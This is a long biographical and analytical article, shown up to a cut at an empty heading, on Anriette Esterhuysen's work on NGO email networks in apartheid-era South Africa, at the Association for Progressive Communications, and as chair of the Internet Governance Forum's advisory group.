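# Anriette Esterhuysen: from NGO email networks in South Africa to global internet governance

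## How did South African activists get email, and what was Esterhuysen's part in it?

Anriette Esterhuysen is a South African activist and information worker who has spent most of her career on computer networks for civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as NGOs, unions, churches and campaign groups. In the 1990s she ran SANGONeT, the Southern African NGO Network, which sold internet access to these groups and trained them to use it. From 2000 to 2017 she was executive director of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations that work with communications technology. In 2020 and 2021 she chaired the group that advises the UN Secretary-General on the programme of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF).

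The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a UN forum where governments, companies, civil society and engineers discuss internet policy without negotiating binding decisions. It came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. It follows the multistakeholder approach, in which governments make policy together with business, civil society and the technical community. Esterhuysen came to these institutions from library work in South Africa, at a time when the government was trying to control what its opponents could tell the outside world.

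### Church libraries and modems

Esterhuysen studied social science, musicology and librarianship at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, where she was campus coordinator for the South African Student Press Union. She was active against apartheid from 1980. She later became chief librarian of the South African Council of Churches, where she also ran training in documentation, which means collecting and indexing papers so that others can find and use them.

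A church body was a useful place to be because, according to Rising Voices' *Early local efforts linking activists during the pre internet days* (2017), unions and religious organisations were the only openly anti-apartheid institutions that could still operate on the ground at the height of the repression. They also had partners abroad, so they had a reason to want a cheap way to send messages internationally.

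Esterhuysen was introduced to email in Zimbabwe, where she was organising workshops for the Ecumenical Documentation and Information Centre for Eastern and Southern Africa. She had met Interdoc, a network of groups that already used email, through an NGO in Rome. In December 1987 a Dutch member of Interdoc came to one of the workshops and demonstrated a modem. This was almost certainly Michael Polman of the Antenna Foundation. In a study for APC's annual report of 2000, the Uruguayan journalist Roberto Elissalde writes that Polman was in Zimbabwe in 1987 to talk about email for civil society groups, and that Esterhuysen met him that year.

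From then on, she and her colleagues taught email at every workshop and supplied the participants with modems. She recalled for Rising Voices that at least 5% of the group managed to stay connected, through long-distance calls from one modem to another, until cheaper networks reached them in the early 1990s. She was astonished that even that many did.

### WorkNet

WorkNet, the email and bulletin-board service that grew into SANGONeT, was mainly the work of people in the labour movement. Esterhuysen did not found it. Taffy Adler, an activist with strong links to British unions, was in touch with groups in Manchester that used email in their campaigns. The Labour and Economic Research Committee, a Johannesburg NGO, made the connection with one of these groups, Poptel, which sent its messages through a commercial provider in Germany. Simone Shall, of the Workplace Information Group, did much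 of the technical work and became WorkNet's first manager.

Elissalde dates the founding to 1987. Early in 1988 a steering group set out to bring in organisations from outside the unions. Esterhuysen joined at this point from the Council of Churches, alongside Noel Stott of the Catholic Bishops' Conference, Lydia Levin of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies and Sibongele Ngubane of the Durban Ecumenical Centre. They were librarians, and only Ngubane had any real knowledge of computers. Paul Boulle, who had pioneered the use of computers among NGOs, helped upgrade the equipment.

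It is uncertain who carried the first software into South Africa. David Barnard (2007), in *Web2forDev*, begins the story of SANGONeT with two floppy disks that somebody smuggled in during the late 1980s. Alan Finlay wrote a longer history, *The SANGONeT Story*, the same year. In Medialternatives' blog adaptation of it, *Worknet, Sangonet & the struggle for digital freedom*, the disks arrive from Sussex with 64 kilobytes of memory and an external modem. The garbled wording there makes Finlay, the historian, appear to be the person who carried them, which looks like an error in the adaptation.

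The service stayed small. In a 1991 article for the Internet Society's newsletter, Geoff Sears and Mike Jensen, an engineer who set up many of Africa's early email systems, counted about 150 users among unions, human rights groups, the alternative press, documentation centres and church groups. Several of these users shared what they received with many more people. Mike Holderness (1992) reported in *Workers unite on the network* that the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union searched foreign databases for health and safety information that it had previously had to request from its international federation in Geneva. The union federation Cosatu emailed newspaper articles out for translation into Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu and Sotho, until it found that its members preferred to read in English.

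Adler told Holderness that in 1988 the authorities mostly only monitored WorkNet, though "they cut our links at certain crucial moments", when they expected it to be sending something out. So although WorkNet was fast and cheap, its users had very little secrecy.

### How the mail travelled

WorkNet's automated link abroad used FidoNet, a network of computers that exchanged messages over ordinary telephone lines. Its store-and-forward email waited on a server until that server telephoned the next one and passed on a batch, so nobody needed a permanent connection. In *Overwriting the early internet in Africa*, a July 2026 interview, Esterhuysen compares the servers to post offices.

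A user in Johannesburg wrote a message and dialled into WorkNet's bulletin board with a local call. Software there converted the message to the FidoNet format and moved it to a second machine. Twice a day, according to Medialternatives, WorkNet's server dialled the GreenNet/Poptel server in Britain, sent the waiting messages and collected those for South Africa. GreenNet, APC's member in London, relayed the outgoing mail to other networks.

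If, for example, the calls took place at noon and midnight (ignoring time zones), a message written at 13:00 would wait on the server for eleven hours. If the recipient in Britain answered at 09:00, the answer would wait three hours for the next call and arrive at noon, 23 hours after the first message was written. The two messages would have spent fourteen of those hours waiting for a call. If the first message had been written at 11:30 and answered that afternoon, the reply would have arrived at midnight, twelve and a half hours later.

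The delay made the system very economical. Jensen and Sears reported that users with a modem of the time reliably got 220 characters a second, even over fairly poor lines. The software compressed text to as little as a third of its size before sending it, so the line had to hold for only a minute to carry about 40,000 characters, or some 6,500 words.

### SANGONeT

WorkNet merged with Handsnet to become SANGONeT. Handsnet was a project of the Development Resources Centre, which supported South African NGOs. Esterhuysen had ties to both sides of the merger. She was the centre's director of information services in 1992 and 1993, and had set up a library and an online news service there.

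Sources disagree on the dates. Elissalde writes that WorkNet changed its name in 1992 and joined APC in 1993. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Anriette Esterhuysen*, a biography written for her 2013 induction, dates her joining SANGONeT to 1992, while other biographies date her appointment as its first executive director to 1994. SANGONeT's formation is usually dated to 1993. These differences probably arose because the merger took a year or two and writers picked different moments in it.

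Under her direction SANGONeT sold internet connections and website hosting to NGOs, unions and community organisations, and taught their staff to use both. It also advised government bodies and companies. When Nelson Mandela gave his inaugural speech to the first democratically elected parliament in 1994, SANGONeT published the full text online within minutes. Elissalde is wrong that SANGONeT became South Africa's first internet service provider in 1994. The Internetworking Company of South Africa had already connected four companies commercially on 1 November 1993, and six more a week later, according to the journalist Arthur Goldstuck, whom Dinesh Balliah cites in *Elijah's Network*, a seminar paper from about 2001.

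Esterhuysen was also a founder of Women'sNet, which began as a SANGONeT programme to help South African women find and use information technology for social action. By 2000 it was one of SANGONeT's two flagship projects, alongside Africa Pulse, a website for social workers and local communities about social and economic development in southern Africa.

SANGONeT reached beyond South Africa through a FidoNet hub. The Internet Hall of Fame credits the hub with linking universities and NGOs in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe, among other places, to global networks, as part of a collaboration between APC and the UN Development Programme. The Zimbabwean link dates from WorkNet's time. In 1991 MANGO, a bulletin board that several NGOs ran jointly in Harare, connected to Johannesburg three times a day. One of those NGOs was the documentation centre for which Esterhuysen had organised her workshops.

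Malawi is the best documented case. Paulos Nyirenda, who built the network at the University of Malawi, described it in *Case Studies on Electronic Networking* (National Academies Press), a collection of reports by African operators from the mid-1990s. He started in 1993 with a computer borrowed from the physics department. International mail went first through Zambia, then from November 1993 through Rhodes University in South Africa, and from April 1994 through SANGONeT, whose computer dialed Malawi twice a day, later three times. Sending a page of text abroad cost about 3 Malawian kwacha, roughly a twentieth of the price of a fax. Lawyers inside and outside the country used the network to exchange drafts of Malawi's new constitution, and the local press reported that they could not have met their deadline without it.

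Nyirenda's account of who paid differs from the Hall of Fame's. According to Nyirenda, SANGONeT's help to Malawi, which involved new modems, was part of a project funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre and managed by the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Separately, Esterhuysen was a member of the African Technical Advisory Committee of the commission's African Information Society Initiative.

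### The university network

A second group of South Africans got email out of the country at the same time, with less money and no political programme. At Rhodes University in Grahamstown, Mike Lawrie, François Jacot-Guillarmod and Dave Wilson wanted an international link for academics, but sanctions made it hard to get one. The University of Cape Town had connected for three weeks before somebody cut it off. The Rhodes team used FidoNet to get around the problem. The computer scientist Pat Terry brought the software home from a conference on floppy disks, a gift from Randy Bush, an engineer in Portland, Oregon. On 2 February 1989 the team sent its first message to Bush.

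Bush had grown up boycotting South Africa, and agreed to carry traffic only for universities and NGOs that did not support apartheid. Some of this traffic was political. Julienne Du Toit writes in *How a few tech mavericks started the Internet in South Africa* that Lawrie helped the Black Sash, a women's human rights organisation, send out reports of killings in Uitenhage that the authorities had hushed up. In November 1991 Rhodes opened a permanent line to Portland using TCP/IP, the internet's own protocols.

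Rhodes had already been exchanging email with computers outside Africa for a year when GreenNet's gateway began in 1990. This contradicts APC's own history, which describes the gateway as the first means of exchanging email between computers in Africa and the rest of the world. Zambia's university also got its internet mail through Rhodes, from November 1991 to December 1994, although the Hall of Fame includes the university in its description of SANGONeT's hub. The mail travelled by three calls a day, which the South African university network paid for. Any SANGONeT traffic with Zambia must therefore have been mostly with other users or at other times. In Malawi, the share of failed calls fell from nearly all in October 1993 to about 18% in March 1994, before SANGONeT took over the route.

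Balliah stresses that the universities' network served an already privileged part of the population, and that the list of members its organisers sent to the Post Office for approval in 1988 left out the historically black institutions. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the list included the University of the Western Cape, which the apartheid government had set up for people it classed as coloured. WorkNet's founders had started with the unions and churches, where the people excluded from the universities' network were. The universities had more advanced technology, but WorkNet and SANGONeT did more to widen access.

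### Did the commercial internet set Africa back?

Asked in the 2026 interview what changed when the commercial internet arrived, Esterhuysen answered, "It destroyed what we had." She added, "It put us back 10 years." FidoNet suited places with few telephones and bad lines. On the internet, both computers have to be online at the same moment, and a dropped line ends the session. Once that became the norm, she argues, people without good lines could not take part, and Africa lost a lead it has never recovered.

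She also complains about software. APC's members wrote their own programs and shared the code freely, and early African providers used free software too. Then Microsoft pushed an internet server package that she calls "terrible software and very insecure", and many non-profit providers adopted it. She gives no figures for how many did.

Medialternatives, following Finlay, gives a rival explanation, that WorkNet's service had to close because commercial companies such as MWEB and iAfrica offered better connections at lower prices. The engineers at Rhodes had run into FidoNet's limits well before any company competed with them. Its store-and-forward system was cheap for a small network, but as traffic grew, their telephone calls came to cost twice as much as a permanent line, according to Balliah. SANGONeT itself sold full internet access in these years, with Esterhuysen in charge.

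Prices were not lower everywhere, though. In Uganda in January 1996, the university's email service charged an individual or small NGO $30 a month. StarCom, a commercial company, charged $100 for a full dial-up internet account, and another company charged $50 for three hours a month plus $50 to join. In Ethiopia, a modest permanent line to the United States would have cost $11,700 a month, and households waited three to five years for a telephone.

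User counts from Zambia allow a fairly direct comparison of FidoNet and full internet service. The University of Zambia opened a full internet service through its own company, Zamnet, and kept FidoNet running beside it. Neil Robinson published the counts in the National Academies Press collection just after the change. By mid-1995 the internet service had 193 accounts and FidoNet had 67. In Lusaka province, which contains the capital, the internet service led by 165 to 38, but elsewhere it had 28 accounts to FidoNet's 29. Health users, many of them in rural areas, still favoured FidoNet by 30 to 18, while all 46 commercial customers had chosen the internet.

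Those numbers support her point about the telephone lines. Half the users outside the capital's province were still on the older system, and Robinson says rural users stayed because of weak lines and expensive trunk calls. But the internet did not have to destroy FidoNet. Zambia kept both because a university owned the provider and wanted to serve its existing users. A company with no such obligation would have had little reason to maintain a second system for a few dozen rural clinics, so her argument is strongest when it concerns the choices providers made.

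The figures contradict "10 years" as a statement about how many Africans were online. In the mid-1990s the East African Internet Association's members, who included most of the providers in five countries, had at least 3,000 users between them. Malawi had more than 600. Balliah quotes an estimate by Jensen that in September 2000 Africa had over a million internet subscribers, about 150,000 of them outside South Africa and North Africa. That was very few for some fifty countries, but many times the number FidoNet had reached. FidoNet also could not help people without a telephone, who were the great majority. In 1998 Africa had 12% of the world's population and 2% of its telephones.

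She may mean that Africa fell behind richer regions, which were adding users far faster. That is plausible, but the shortage of telephones would have caused much the same gap whichever protocol had won. The loss she describes affected a smaller group, the clinics, missions and NGOs outside the big cities that had a bad phone line and a working FidoNet account. To support her case, she would need to show how many of them found another connection when their local node closed, and she does not give a figure.

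## What did she do as head of the Association for Progressive Communications?

Esterhuysen had represented SANGONeT on APC's council since 1993 and had sat on APC's board since 1997. She became executive director in mid-2000. APC gave the month as May in its annual report for 2000, but as June when it later announced her successor.

APC was small. Chat Garcia Ramilo, the gender and development specialist from the Philippines who eventually succeeded Esterhuysen, wrote in a letter for APC that it had five staff and 22 member organisations. The annual report lists 20 members, including eight in Europe and two in Africa. APC's income that year was $667,838, about three quarters of it from grants and less than a tenth from members' fees, and it spent about $5,000 more than it received. The staff were spread across several countries and worked together by email.

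### From selling email to arguing about policy

Most APC members, like SANGONeT, had started out selling email and internet access to NGOs, and by 2000 that business was failing. Members in most parts of the world faced the same cheaper commercial competition as SANGONeT, according to Mark Surman, who had run the Canadian member. In 2000 the members in the United States and Canada sold their connectivity businesses. Others moved into training and website development. APC ran business planning workshops for members and produced ActionApps, a free program that let NGO staff update a website without technical skills.

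APC's members needed new work because they had lost the access market, but they had other reasons to choose policy. Telephone monopolies, and the rules governments set for them, heavily affected what an NGO paid to get online. Members had also faced their first legal threat. According to APC's *Annual Report 2015* (2016), the multinational company Biwater threatened two of them in the late 1990s, one in Britain and one in South Africa, over a news article in their online archives. Thirteen APC members responded by posting copies of the article. The South African member must have been SANGONeT, then under Esterhuysen, because APC allowed only one member per country.

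In May 2000 APC's council, on which every member has a seat, met in Hungary and made internet rights one of its three priorities. This covered both free expression and regulation that would bring affordable access to poor communities. Esterhuysen was just becoming director, so the members deserve at least as much credit as she does for the change of direction. In October the council opened membership, until then limited to non-profit internet or email providers, to any organisation that promoted the use of the internet for social justice, including ethical businesses. It also allowed several organisations to join from the same country.

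Some of APC's later policy work was national. From about 2004 APC employed "network animators" in five African countries to get officials, companies and NGOs talking about telecommunications policy. Kenya's government then adopted a new policy and legalised telephone calls over the internet. In 2009 Peru's regulators made operators drop plans for a two-tier internet. APC credits both results to its own or its partners' advocacy in an anniversary chronology, but the chronology has little room for anyone else's role, and regulators usually have several reasons for their decisions.

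### Civil society at WSIS

APC's largest campaign of these years focused on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). In her introduction to APC's annual report for 2003, Esterhuysen wrote that WSIS had galvanised the staff, many members and several partner organisations. APC already had experience with the UN, having run the online communications centre for NGOs and delegates at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Before the WSIS meeting in Geneva, it held its first training workshops on technology policy, in Africa and India, so that more activists could follow the negotiations.

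Esterhuysen's 2024 essay *Cornerstone, Achilles heel or “fake news”?* describes how civil society took part in the talks. It appeared in Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a series of reports that APC has published since 2007. Hundreds of organisations each came with their own priorities. They nominated people they respected to a "civil society bureau", which tried to build a common position and feed it into the formal talks. Any group that disagreed could still publish its own statement. The system worked less well in the second phase, when what she calls quasi-NGO delegates overran the meetings.

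Civil society got some of what it wanted in the declaration that governments adopted in Geneva in 2003. The declaration gives business and civil society a role in developing the information society and, "as appropriate", in decision-making. Esterhuysen calls this "really quite revolutionary at the time", although "as appropriate" let governments choose when to include them in decisions.

Governments could not agree in Geneva on who should run the internet, so the UN Secretary-General set up a working group of people from inside and outside government to study the question. APC says its peers nominated it to take part, and it credits the group with proposing the format of the IGF. The group also wrote a definition of internet governance that is still widely used. It covers the shared rules and programmes that governments, business and civil society develop "in their respective roles".

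At the final meeting, in Tunis in 2005, the Tunisian government restricted free expression and sabotaged civil society events. APC and its partners asked foreign diplomats for support, got local human rights advocates into the international press and publicised the attacks.

From 2002 to 2005, Esterhuysen belonged to the UN ICT Task Force, which promoted the use of information technology for development. She also sat on the WSIS working group on financing mechanisms, which considered how to pay for such technology in poorer countries. The Internet Hall of Fame lists both positions but doesn't describe what she argued in either, so it is hard to tell how much difference she made there. Her part in WSIS is clearest as head of the APC, which trained other people to take part.

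### The Internet Rights Charter

APC drew up its Internet Rights Charter at the start of the 2000s, around the same time as a series of meetings on internet rights in Asia, Europe and Latin America. The charter describes what people should be able to expect online, on subjects such as access, free expression, privacy and internet governance. APC published a second edition in about 2006, with translations into more than 20 languages. APC also turned the improvised response to Biwater into a permanent network of members ready to copy any website under threat.

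An NGO's charter gives campaigners a common list of demands, though it isn't legally binding. APC later worked with others on similar documents, including the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, which it launched with its partners in 2014. Organisations from ten African countries helped draft the declaration.

The women's programme began before Esterhuysen became director and had its own leaders, including Karen Banks and Ramilo, who led it for eight years. In 2000 it accounted for almost half of APC's spending on programmes and projects. Its best-known campaign, Take Back the Tech!, began in 2006 and opposes violence against women online. In 2013 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution with a paragraph on such violence, which APC regards as a milestone in its advocacy.

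### The 2012 resolution on rights online

On 5 July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, adopted its first resolution on internet freedom, *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet*. Its central clause affirms that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online". The resolution also calls on states to promote internet access. APC described it at the time as evidence of its own network's impact.

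In 2011 Frank La Rue, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, presented a report on the internet to the Human Rights Council. Forty governments responded with a statement that the same human rights apply offline and online. Sweden then proposed that the Council hold an expert panel on the subject. In September 2011 APC issued a statement supporting the proposal and collected fifteen endorsements, including those of Human Rights Watch, Article 19 and Reporters Without Borders. About six of the fifteen came from APC's own members. APC wanted the discussion to eventually cover economic, social and cultural rights.

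Esterhuysen spoke at the panel in Geneva on 29 February 2012, as did Carlos Afonso, who had helped found APC and directed its first Brazilian member. She said afterwards, in APC's *Human Rights Council*, that it was "extremely encouraging" to hear states agree on the principle. Four months later, the states put it in a resolution.

In an independent account, *The United Nations Human Rights Council and the Internet Society*, Seidler (2012) credits the text to governments and does not mention APC. He names six governments that proposed it: Sweden, the United States, Brazil, Nigeria, Turkey and Tunisia, which had changed its government since 2005. He attended the drafting sessions on behalf of the Internet Society, an association that supports the development of the internet, and writes that NGOs, which cannot formally propose wording, have "very limited possibilities" to influence the Council.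 His suggested reference to the "open Internet" reached the final text only because a government delegate took it up.

These accounts are compatible if APC's claim is modest. APC helped build support for the panel, and two people from its network spoke there. But forty governments had endorsed the central sentence before APC issued its statement, and six governments wrote the resolution. APC may have lobbied some of these governments earlier, which would strengthen its claim, but its statements from the time do not describe any such meetings.

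The breadth of support is also a little misleading. APC counts 85 co-sponsors, but the list it published has 71 names, so some states probably signed late. *Human Rights Council backs Internet freedom* (2012), a news report, puts India with China and Russia among the countries that opposed the idea, yet India is on the list of co-sponsors. According to Seidler, the sponsors won this wide agreement partly by leaving out any mention of when states may limit rights, the subject some governments most wanted to discuss. A state could sign the resolution without conceding anything on that subject. Seidler thought the resolution's practical effect was difficult to assess.

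### AfriSIG and the Global Commission

APC had trained activists for WSIS because few of them knew how such negotiations worked. The African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) offers similar training to people from across Africa. APC started it in 2013 with the e-Africa programme of NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. The first course, in Durban, had 35 participants from 15 countries.

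According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Esterhuysen Shares Her Favorite Internet Initiative* (2015), few African countries then had a lasting forum where government, business, civil society and engineers could work out internet policy together. Esterhuysen told the Hall of Fame that Africans care about how the internet is governed and by whom, "and not only about getting access to it".

She convenes AfriSIG and teaches there. In 2025 the school ran eighteen sessions, on subjects from the internet's core protocols to cybercrime, human rights and the environment. She gave the opening lecture on what internet governance is and co-taught two other sessions. Participants also did a practical exercise on a UN working group on data governance, and the group's actual chair and two of its members contributed online. The exercise is probably the most useful part of the course for people who will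 soon have to attend such meetings.

By July 2015 the school had 85 graduates from 20 countries, but these figures don't show whether the graduates went on to change anything. A list of those who later joined a delegation, a regulator or the board of a technical body would be better evidence, but neither APC nor the Hall of Fame gives one with the figures. The school's supporters in 2015 included Google, the Internet Society and the digital rights group Access Now, so at least one large company with an interest in African internet policy was helping to fund it.

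Esterhuysen also joined the Global Commission on Internet Governance in January 2014, according to her biography at AfriSIG. The commission, an international advisory panel led by former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, published its recommendations in 2016. While a member, she also sat on the steering committee of 1NET, an advisory forum for people outside government who wanted to improve the way the internet is run.

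### Two awards

The Internet Society inducted Esterhuysen into its Internet Hall of Fame in 2013 as a "Global Connector", a category for people who have contributed significantly to the growth and use of the internet worldwide. Karen Banks, by then APC's finance manager, was inducted in the same category that year. According to Knodel (2013), in *Directoras de APC incluidas en el Salón de la fama de internet*, the society chose Esterhuysen for helping to connect southern Africa while at SANGONeT, and for her work at APC on technology for social justice and development. It honoured Banks as a pioneer of networking for social change since 1990 and for her contribution to the women's programme.

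The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends civil liberties online, gave its 2015 Pioneer Award jointly to Esterhuysen and APC. In its announcement, EFF (2015) cited APC members' early work in bringing email to activists, the women's programme, the Internet Rights Charter and Esterhuysen's own part in connecting Africa. EFF reported after the ceremony that Jeremy Malcolm, who presented the award, spoke of her "fierce" belief that civil society is stronger when it works together. In her absence, two of APC's founders, Mark Graham and Mitra Ardron, read out her thanks, in which she called the internet a "global public good".

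Much of what the two bodies praised happened before 2000 or was mainly the work of other people. EFF acknowledged this by naming the organisation alongside her. The charter and the years of policy work around it are the achievements that belong most clearly to her directorship.

### Handing over

Esterhuysen told the board in December 2016 that she wanted to step down, which may be why some biographies give 2016 as the end of her term. Ramilo took over on 1 April 2017 and assumed full responsibility that June. Esterhuysen stayed on as director of advocacy.

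The announcement lists 74 APC members. That total includes individuals, whom APC had admitted only since 2012, so it is not comparable with the 20 or 22 organisations of 2000. Fascendini lists 51 organisations and 27 individuals at the end of 2016, which means the number of member organisations had grown to about two and a half times its 2000 level. The staff had grown faster, from five to 37 in 2017. Income had reached $3.0 million in 2015, four and a half times the 2000 figure before adjusting for inflation.

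APC had also become more dependent on donors. In 2015, grants supplied 88% of its income and membership fees less than 1%. Money now flowed mostly from APC to its members, and in 2016 it gave them $267,918 in Swedish government funding for their own projects. In 2015 APC spent $397,000 more than it took in, and its reserves fell by almost half.

Esterhuysen's farewell letter for APC is much more about people than campaigns. She thanks her colleagues for putting up with "all my bossiness and interference", and writes that most members face harder conditions than APC itself. Her main claim about the period is that the growth in membership is a sign that organisations want formal ties, with trust and joint decisions, because they have seen the limits of casual networking online.

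That may be true of many of them, but part of the growth has simpler explanations. The rules of 2000 let in organisations that could not have joined before, at a lower price. India and Pakistan, for example, had no members in 2000 but four between them by 2015, none of which had to be an internet provider to qualify. The better evidence for her view is that members kept taking part after joining. More than 91% of member organisations sent somebody to the five regional meetings of 2015, and at the African meeting every member did.

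## What did she do at the Internet Governance Forum, and what came of it?

In November 2019, more than two years after Esterhuysen left the director's job at APC, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to chair the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which advises him on the IGF's programme. She had been a member from 2012 to 2014, while she was still APC's director.

In 2011 and 2012 she had also sat on a UN working group on improvements to the IGF. *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism* (Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, 2021) summarises the group's report. The group accepted that attendance had grown but asked for more people from the poorest countries and more people with disabilities. It suggested funding for groups that rarely came, better online facilities, translation, and special sessions for governments. The UN General Assembly called for the same improvements in 2015,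 when it extended the IGF's mandate for ten years. So the working group had already proposed, by 2012, some of what Esterhuysen later wanted to do as chair.

### How the forum works

The IGF's main event is a meeting of about a week, usually in a different country each year, which takes most of the preceding year to prepare. For the 2021 meeting, according to the IGF's summary, the public could comment on the previous meeting until 20 January and suggest themes until 31 January. The MAG turned the suggestions into issue areas, organisers proposed sessions until 26 May, and the MAG and the secretariat built a programme of 318 sessions. The secretariat publishes "messages" that summarise what people said, rather than a negotiated text.

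Smaller groups work between meetings. Best practice forums and policy networks each take a subject, such as cybersecurity or access, and report on it. Dynamic coalitions are independent groups that form around a shared interest. In an interview with APC on her appointment, Esterhuysen gave the example of community networks, which local people own and run. She said the people running them had used a coalition, workshops and main sessions to displace the assumption that mobile companies would eventually connect everyone. Her claim was about what people say at the IGF, and she did not name a regulator that had changed its rules as a result.

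There are also national, regional and youth forums, which set their own agendas. In 2021 the IGF recognised 141 of them, and 89 held an annual meeting, with about 15,000 participants in total. The host government pays most of the cost of the global meeting. A UN trust fund pays for the secretariat, using donations from governments, technical bodies and companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2022.

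When Esterhuysen took over as chair, the MAG had about 50 members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. Members serve in a personal capacity, and about a third change each year, according to ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law. Under the IGF's terms of reference, the chair serves a renewable one-year term, with travel costs covered but no pay. A column that APC published just after her appointment calls the MAG an "unwieldy conference arrangements committee". The description is unflattering but close to the MAG's formal purpose, which is to prepare a programme and a schedule.

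A chair can run the MAG's meetings, start discussions and ask for studies. But the Secretary-General appoints the members, a UN department administers the trust fund, and governments volunteer to host the forum, often after years of lobbying. A chair therefore achieves most things by persuading other people.

### Her first aim: a MAG where everyone could contribute

Esterhuysen told APC that she wanted a MAG in which members felt able to contribute regardless of their country, gender, age or fluency in English. She had only one face-to-face meeting with the group, in Geneva in January 2020, before the pandemic. The next, in June, was held online over five shorter days instead of the usual three, at hours that suited different time zones (IGF, 2020). The MAG held more than twenty other online meetings in that cycle and another twenty in the next.

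The decision to move the whole annual meeting online too came that June. The MAG adjusted the programme, which ran for twelve days in two phases, and chose a new theme, "Internet for human resilience and solidarity". It also helped organise coffee breaks in languages other than English, according to the IGF (2020). Digital Watch's *Open mic and feedback session* (2020) reports that speakers at the closing feedback session praised the online format but disagreed about how to use it in future.

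All of this made it easier to take part, but the IGF's summaries don't show whether the quieter members of the MAG spoke more, because they count meetings and not speakers. Comparing who spoke in 2019 and in 2021 would be a much better test of this aim.

### Her other aims: governments, companies and a southern host

When asked how to make the IGF more effective, she said governments and businesses should stay for the whole event, including arguments over subjects such as internet shutdowns. She also promised to "work hard" to get a country in the global South to host. The previous three meetings had been in Geneva, Paris and Berlin, and Poland had already secured the 2020 meeting.

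The IGF's own figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022 cover her two meetings and the one after she left:

| | 2020, online | 2021, Katowice and online | 2022, Addis Ababa and online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6,150 | 10,371 | 5,120 |
| Africa | 15% | 19% | 44% |
| Asia-Pacific | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 12% | 32% | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 35% | 23% | 21% |
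| Developing countries | 40% | 36% | 67% |
| Governments | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| Private sector | 18% | 25% | 16% |

While she was chair, government attendance rose from about 1,000 people to nearly 2,000 because the whole meeting grew, but governments' share of participants hardly changed. Company attendance rose more, from about 1,100 people to 2,600, though many of the newcomers were probably Polish, and van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses found that business attendance had been rising since 2017. Based on the IGF's percentages, developing countries sent roughly 340 government participants in 2020 and developed countries sent about 700.

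These figures count people who registered, some of whom may have attended only a ceremony or a private meeting. They don't measure who sat through the difficult sessions, which was her point. The evidence is better for members of parliament, who had a single roundtable in 2019 and 2020, but in 2021 also had three sessions on particular topics and a series of preparatory meetings.

Poland couldn't hold its 2020 meeting in person, so it hosted one in Katowice in 2021. The first year open to another host was 2022, when Ethiopia held the meeting. Africa's share of participants more than doubled, so on the face of it her third aim was a complete success.

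The number of African participants grew less sharply than Africa's share, from about 1,970 in 2021 to about 2,250 in 2022, when Ethiopians were the largest national group. The number of participants from all developing countries fell, from about 3,700 to 3,400. Africa's share rose mainly because some 3,100 eastern Europeans stayed away. African participation had grown more the year before, from about 920 to 1,970, while Esterhuysen was chair and the meeting was in Poland. Remote hubs, where people gather locally to join online, may have helped. Africa had 14 in 2020 and about 23 in 2021.

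Attending in person still matters, though, as the Katowice meeting showed. In August 2021, APC (2021) had warned that a partly in-person meeting could deepen inequality while travel restrictions lasted. Feedback published by the IGF after the meeting describes "arbitrary denials of visas", including to APC staff, and cancellations when the Omicron variant led to new travel limits days before the opening. The next meeting, in Ethiopia, removed some of those obstacles for Africans. The IGF then went to Japan, Saudi Arabia and Norway.

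### What can be credited to the chair?

Her clearest personal contribution is probably the study by van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, of the think tank Research ICT Africa. She writes in its foreword that when she became chair, people kept calling for a more inclusive IGF without citing any evidence about who attended. The secretariat even grouped developed and developing countries together in regions such as Asia-Pacific.

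The researchers found that the venue changed the regional mix of participants much more than the total number. Only about 5% of participants since 2015 had come from the poorest countries. IGF staff had written 47% of the messages on four mailing lists for work between meetings. The researchers could not get the UN's records of who had collected a badge, and they warned that the data they had were inconsistent. Figures still conflicted in 2020, when one set of IGF statistics puts developing countries at 40% of participants and an IGF infographic puts the global South at 45%.

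She also started a series of online discussions in 2020 about Secretary-General Guterres's plans for a stronger IGF. Further consultations in 2021 contributed to his decision to create a Leadership Panel, a group of prominent people to promote the forum's work. According to UN News' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022), its first ten members included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Paul Mitchell was MAG chair by the time they were appointed.

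It is harder to say how much credit she deserves for the Ethiopian meeting. She had promised to work for a host in the global South, and one came forward at the first opportunity, so she may well have helped. But the Ethiopian government offered to host and paid most of the costs, and the IGF's reports do not describe any role for her in the offer.

### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

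When Guterres appointed her, Esterhuysen was also one of about two dozen members of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. This independent group of former officials, engineers and academics proposed rules of conduct for governments and others online. Its final report, *Advancing Cyberstability*, came out the same month and set out eight norms, or standards of behaviour without the force of law.

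The best-known norm protects the "public core" of the internet. Under it, states and others should not intentionally and substantially damage the systems that everyone's connection depends on, such as data routing, the domain name system and the main cables. Corrupting the domain name system so that addresses stopped working across several countries would breach the norm, but an attack that took one bank offline would not, however harmful it was.

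Another norm forbids cyber operations meant to disrupt the technical infrastructure of elections, such as deleting names from a voter register. It does not cover spreading false stories about a candidate. The narrow wording makes a breach easier to identify but leaves out much of what people mean by election interference. The commissioners issued the norms jointly, so it is hard to say which ones Esterhuysen contributed to.

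### A permanent forum

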